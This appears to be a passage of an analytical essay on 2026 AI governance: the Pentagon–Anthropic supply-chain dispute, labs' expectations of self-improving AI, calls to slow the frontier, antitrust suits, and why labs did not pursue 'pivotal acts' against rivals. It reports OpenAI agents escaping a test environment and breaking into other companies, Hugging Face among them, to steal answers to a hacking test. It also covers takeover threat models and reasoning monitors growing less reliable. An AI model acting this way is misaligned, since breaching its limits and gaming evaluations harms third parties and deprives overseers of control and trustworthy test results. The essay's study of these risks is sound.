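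Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards rather than a ban on advanced AI. They want projects to enforce rules against misuse, check their models for secret loyalties, and share the most capable ones with several stakeholders. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. These measures fit Amodei's coalition fairly well, but they are hard to combine with merging all the laboratories, which would leave only one supplier. Sharing the best models also gives spies more places to steal them from. A plan that relies on a long lead over China requires keeping the models secret, but anyone plotting to seize power would need the same secrecy.

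### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the U.S. government confronted a private developer over who controls AI. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute, based on the court's opinion. Anthropic let the Pentagon use its model Claude, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. These limits closely match Amodei's worries. On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept all lawful uses within three days. It refused. On March 3 he formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

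Besides the contract, officials worried that Anthropic might make its software stop working. They pointed out that the company could alter the model, and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation abroad. Anthropic said it had no remote off switch.

On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the decision by two votes to one. The majority assumed that Anthropic meant well but considered this irrelevant because the law's definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon could not keep using an old one forever. At the hearing, the same two judges had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor were reason enough, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US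 Supply-Risk Label* reported.

If a government can treat a supplier's power over its own model as a security risk regardless of the supplier's motives, a laboratory planning a pivotal act could not expect its good intentions to reassure anyone. The speed of the decision also modestly supports Christiano's prediction that states would respond strongly to a developer's power. The courts were slower, ruling almost seven months after the designation. If AI capability had been doubling every month, the newest models would have become about 100 times as capable in that time.

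Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as covering deliberate and deceptive subversion, not a company's open enforcement of limits the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same treatment. If she is right, buying from several suppliers protects a democracy less than Davidson and colleagues hope, because every supplier will have given up the power to refuse.

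A federal court in California had already ruled for Anthropic on August 27, when it set aside a separate designation made under another law. The appeals court did not dispute that ruling, Bot Mutiny reported, because the other law defines a supply-chain risk more narrowly. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in the Washington case, responded that a company cannot embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations" (AFPI). It argued that officials answerable to the public should set the terms of war. Aschenbrenner makes the same argument for a proper chain of command, but here the government was using it to remove a limit on surveillance of its own citizens.

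Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse wrote on November 20 that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open that month (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

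The dispute is only indirect evidence about pivotal acts. Anthropic openly refused to let a customer do certain things, but it was not preparing to disable its competitors. The government stopped buying from the company but did not seize its models or halt its research. Neither court had to consider what a state could do about a laboratory that had kept its plans secret and already had an AI strong enough to resist.

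## What AI companies asked for in 2026

While Anthropic was arguing with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models, it and its competitors were asking for ways to slow AI development. Their leaders had come to expect that AI would soon build better AI, which was Yudkowsky's main reason in 2008 for predicting a fast takeoff. If people had stopped supporting pivotal acts mainly because they expected gradual progress, some of that support should have returned.

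### Expectations of self-improving AI

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and train their own successors, so each generation can speed up work on the next. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, published around March 2026, reported that officials in Washington would probably laugh at the idea but AI researchers in San Francisco took it seriously. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of the year. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expected AI "research interns" by September and was aiming for a fully automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI announced in September that it had built its intern, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

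Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios there was more than a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI would be able to build a better version of itself without help. His estimate doesn't contradict Cotra's, since his deadline is two years later. Anthropic's new research institute, which Clark heads, wanted to hold "fire drills" for an intelligence explosion to test how laboratory leaders, boards and governments would make decisions during one.

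In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave some of the evidence behind these expectations. In March 2025 the company's best model succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. A year later its best model did as well on 12-hour tasks, which means the task length doubled every four months. Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems. Anthropic also asked each new model to speed up a small AI training program. In May 2025 the model made it about three times as fast, and by April 2026 a newer model made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

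Anthropic also gave its AI agents the open alignment problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

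By September the leaders of both companies were saying that self-improvement had started or soon would. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that internal results gave him "a strong expectation" that progress could continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement. Dario Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation.

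Some of the evidence went against them. In March, Transformer reported that OpenAI's best model could solve only 8% of the tasks in a benchmark based on research and engineering problems that had delayed OpenAI's own staff. Cotra wrote that fully automating the work "still seems like a tall order". Anthropic tested its models' judgement by asking them for the next step in real research sessions. Another Claude model, which could see how each session had turned out, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. The best model in April proposed a better step 64% of the time when the researcher had been about to take a wrong turn, but the models did so only about 20% of the time when the researcher's choice had been strong. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that Claude is better at carrying out experiments than at choosing them. Anthropic answered the objection that choosing matters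 most by arguing that great ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from enlarging a system, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which AI already does well.

Anthropic's engineers were each adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but the company said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Its research staff estimated in March that AI made them about four times as productive, but the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Computing power may also limit progress, because automated researchers still have to wait for experiments to run.

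These doubts concern how fast self-improvement will be and when it will start. Even so, both Christiano, who had revised his estimate, and the people running the leading laboratories had come to expect much faster progress than most critics of pivotal acts had assumed in 2022.

### Fast laboratories and a slower world

*When AI builds itself* warns that even very fast progress in a laboratory may not change the rest of the world at the same speed. It applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which states that the parts of a process that nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI does a share *a* of the work and does it *s* times as fast as before, then

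overall speedup = 1 / (1 − a + a/s)

Suppose AI works 50 times as fast as people. If it can do 95% of an 18-month research project, the project takes a little over five weeks. If it can do only 30% of an 18-month treaty negotiation, by drafting texts and analysing proposals, the negotiation still takes about 13 months. Anthropic gives elections, friendships and learning what a drug does over decades of use as examples of things that intelligence cannot speed up. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* similarly noted that companies have to redesign their work before they can use new AI fully, and that people inside the laboratories still chose the research goals and checked the results.

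This makes it harder to say whether a takeoff is fast. World output might barely change while a laboratory's AI becomes far more capable than any human, so slow economic growth does not guarantee that governments will have time to react. But a pivotal act would meet some of the same obstacles. A laboratory that wanted to destroy GPUs with tiny machines would have to build and test the machines, which takes time however clever the designer is. Hacking into rivals' data centres involves fewer physical steps, so it could become possible much sooner.

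In September Amodei said he worried that within six to twelve months, a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. That would leave less time than most treaties have taken, but enough to pass emergency legislation.

### From an option to slow down to legal limits

The companies' requests became more specific over the summer and autumn. In June, *When AI builds itself* argued only that the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing development. Anthropic expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It thought that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would accomplish much less because it would only "change who the front-runner is". Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, so verification would be difficult, and a developer that secretly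 continued might take the lead.

Amodei also wanted governments to be able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He doubted that they would move quickly, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which they attacked to steal the answers to a test of their hacking skills. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories, including Amodei and Pachocki, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support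 an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to the statement, every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone (reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Leo Gao of OpenAI, one of the signatories, compared the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and concluded, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." A supporter of pivotal acts could have accepted his premise and reached a very different conclusion.

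In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. He wanted voluntary slowdowns to become common until there were shared safety standards that developers would have to meet before continuing. Auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce these standards. He also wanted to prevent an extreme concentration of power once a few people with a large computer could do the work of thousands of experts.

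A few days later, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that the evaluators could check safety practices during training as well as finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law made such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, without waiting for others.

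Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. Studying them to learn how to align advanced AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. The models of 2026 showed the relevant failures, so he believed an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) described options for the international step that ranged from modest to very ambitious. The easiest agreement would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require countries to test models before release, and the hardest would limit how fast AI could improve itself. Amodei argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from extremely fast to only somewhat fast. He compared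 this with Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

People outside the companies also called for limits. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state laws on advanced AI asked the laboratories to agree on a joint plan for slowing down immediately. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that domestic regulation might have to come before an international agreement. The group also published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and quickly becomes superintelligent, so a belief in slow takeoff can hardly explain why it chose regulation.

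The federal government was less interested. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

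### Amodei's proposals for legislation

In September, Amodei called on governments to make some of this restraint compulsory by requiring other leading companies to admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic had promised to do. According to Axios, he had already written in June that governments might later need even stricter rules if AI became more of a threat.

A power to block models would give a government the means to stop a dangerous project, roughly as Critch had wanted. But if it could block only a model's release, it might act too late, because the model could already have helped build its successor inside the laboratory.

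In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace overall. Amodei still considered a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", because it might let authoritarian states build advanced AI first and because he believed developers could build it safely. His plan is therefore much milder than MIRI's treaty, since it would slow the leading companies without ending the acute risk period.

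### The antitrust dispute

An agreement between the companies to slow down might be illegal under American law. The Sherman Act forbids competitors from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they treat some kinds as automatically illegal, including agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026) explained in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause could easily count as one of these.

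| How the pause works | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each laboratory decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each laboratory signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger a pause | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still limits the others |
| The laboratories sign a formal agreement with each other | High, because a court may condemn it without considering its purpose |
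| A law requires them to stop | Little or none |

The features that make a pause reliable, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, would also help prove that an illegal agreement existed. A safety defence might fail. Engineers once argued before the Supreme Court that competitive bidding endangered the public by lowering the quality of their work, but the court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act.

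Amodei therefore asked for a narrow antitrust waiver to let competitors talk about safety. Governments would have to permit these conversations but not take part in them, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). An American waiver would not apply in Europe, where the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004. Altman agreed with Amodei about slowing down and promised that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too. He was in favour of federal safety standards, but in his view OpenAI could get on with safety work without waiting for a new law or a waiver. A day later, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

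On September 18, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of illegally agreeing to improve their products more slowly. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint based almost entirely on public statements. The complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The subscribers cite Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof of intent. They want triple damages and a court order, but they do not allege that the companies invented their safety concerns.

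Other critics doubted that the companies should set the pace. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should regulate itself, and pointed out that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while his company was ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, reported that Amodei had himself expressed discomfort with AI leaders being in charge.

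These people objected to companies that wanted to restrain themselves. If a private agreement to slow down looks like an abuse of power, a company that disabled its competitors would have almost no chance of convincing the public that it had the right to do so. The dispute also shows a practical weakness in Critch's idea of a pivotal process, because companies that tried to act together without a law authorizing it were soon in court.

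### Restraint at home and pressure on rivals

The companies accepted some unilateral action, but only on their own work. OpenAI paused part of its model development after the Hugging Face attack, and Pachocki said that it would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". OpenAI also put off selling shares to the public that year while it continued its safety work. These decisions cost money, so they are better evidence of sincere worry than an essay would be.

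Neither *When AI builds itself* nor *An Alien Mind* proposes that a company use AI to stop its competitors. In November Amodei came close to rejecting the strategy behind MIRI's 2017 plan when he wrote that Anthropic's approach did not mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He wanted to influence other companies by example, for instance by recruiting people who cared about safety and asking them to tell the employers they turned down why they chose Anthropic. But he also wanted democracies to stay ahead of China, so he did not object to every decisive lead.

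Pachocki's case for continuing to build stronger models is closer to the old argument. He thought the best reason was that the world would need powerful, aligned AI to secure computer networks, stop rogue agents as they acted and invent new kinds of defence. These defences could develop in the small steps that Christiano favoured. They would look more like a pivotal act if a company's AI had to enter other people's computers to stop a rogue agent, but Pachocki did not suggest that.

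Unilateral restraint also has an escape clause. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposed that each laboratory work out how fast it could safely advance and promise not to go faster, but a laboratory could break the promise if keeping it would mean falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. Dai's objection to the race for a safe AI applies here too, because every laboratory can easily believe that its competitor is less cautious.

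### Why the companies did not ask for more

We can't tell from these public statements whether support for pivotal acts has revived among people who don't speak for a company. But the statements do raise the question of why companies this worried about self-improving AI asked for evaluators and laws. At least four reasons are possible, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Possible reason | What it predicts |
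|---|---|
| They accept the legitimacy objections | They would refuse even with a long lead and an AI they trusted |
| They lack the lead or the trusted AI | Interest would return if one company got far ahead and solved alignment |
| The law and their reputations keep them quiet | People with less to lose would support pivotal acts more openly |
| They don't expect a fast enough takeoff | People who expect the fastest takeoff would propose the most drastic measures |

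The companies' own statements fit the lack of means best, because they describe problems that make it unsafe to give an AI a drastic task. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Pachocki admitted that reading models' written reasoning, OpenAI's main way of monitoring them, was becoming less reliable.

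The leading companies were also close in capability. In the two months before the employees' statement, the Trump administration had Anthropic suspend its newest models for several weeks, then made OpenAI delay GPT-5.6 because officials found that it had similar abilities. If one company was two months ahead and capability was doubling every four months, its system would be only about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. Secret models may have been further apart, and nobody knows how large an advantage a pivotal act would require. Still, a company with such a small known lead could not count on disabling its rivals before they responded.

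The legitimacy objections also appear in the same documents. Amodei wrote that society must have a say in how people use AI, and Anthropic complained that a pause by one company would not create the missing public deliberation. But a company can easily renounce a power it doesn't have. To know whether a company refused on principle or for practical reasons, we would need to see one with a clear lead and an AI it had good reason to trust, and no company was in that position in 2026.

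The companies' silence is almost no evidence of what their leaders believe, because fear of the law and of public opinion gave even supporters of pivotal acts a reason to keep quiet. If a chief executive who opposed pivotal acts would never speak in favour of them, and one who privately supported them would keep quiet 95% of the time, silence should raise the probability of opposition only from 50% to about 51%. The subscriber lawsuit made this caution more reasonable, since lawyers had presented a chief executive's essay as the first half of an alleged conspiracy. Yet Altman discussed coordination publicly despite the legal risk, so the law did not silence everyone on every subject.

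Statements from people outside the companies are more informative. The AI Futures Project sells no AI models and has less to lose from an unpopular proposal, but it also recommended regulation and international agreements. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and plainly did not trust either to win the race safely. Others may still support pivotal acts privately, but both examples suggest that fear of lawsuits is not the only reason for the companies' position.

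People may still have expected takeoff to be too slow to make anyone desperate. Amodei hoped to gain a year or two and use part of it to pass laws, which makes sense only if self-improvement leaves months or years to act. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* called limits on AI that designs better AI the biggest question in the debate over slowing down, so people were still arguing about how to prevent the fastest takeoffs rather than what to do once one had begun. But Gao expected something like a nuclear chain reaction and asked for coordination, the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

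Government intervention also gave the companies an alternative that MIRI had not counted on in 2017. When the administration suspended Anthropic's models, it showed that a government could take a leading developer's product off the market within weeks, but it had not yet shown that it could stop a developer from training a model in secret.
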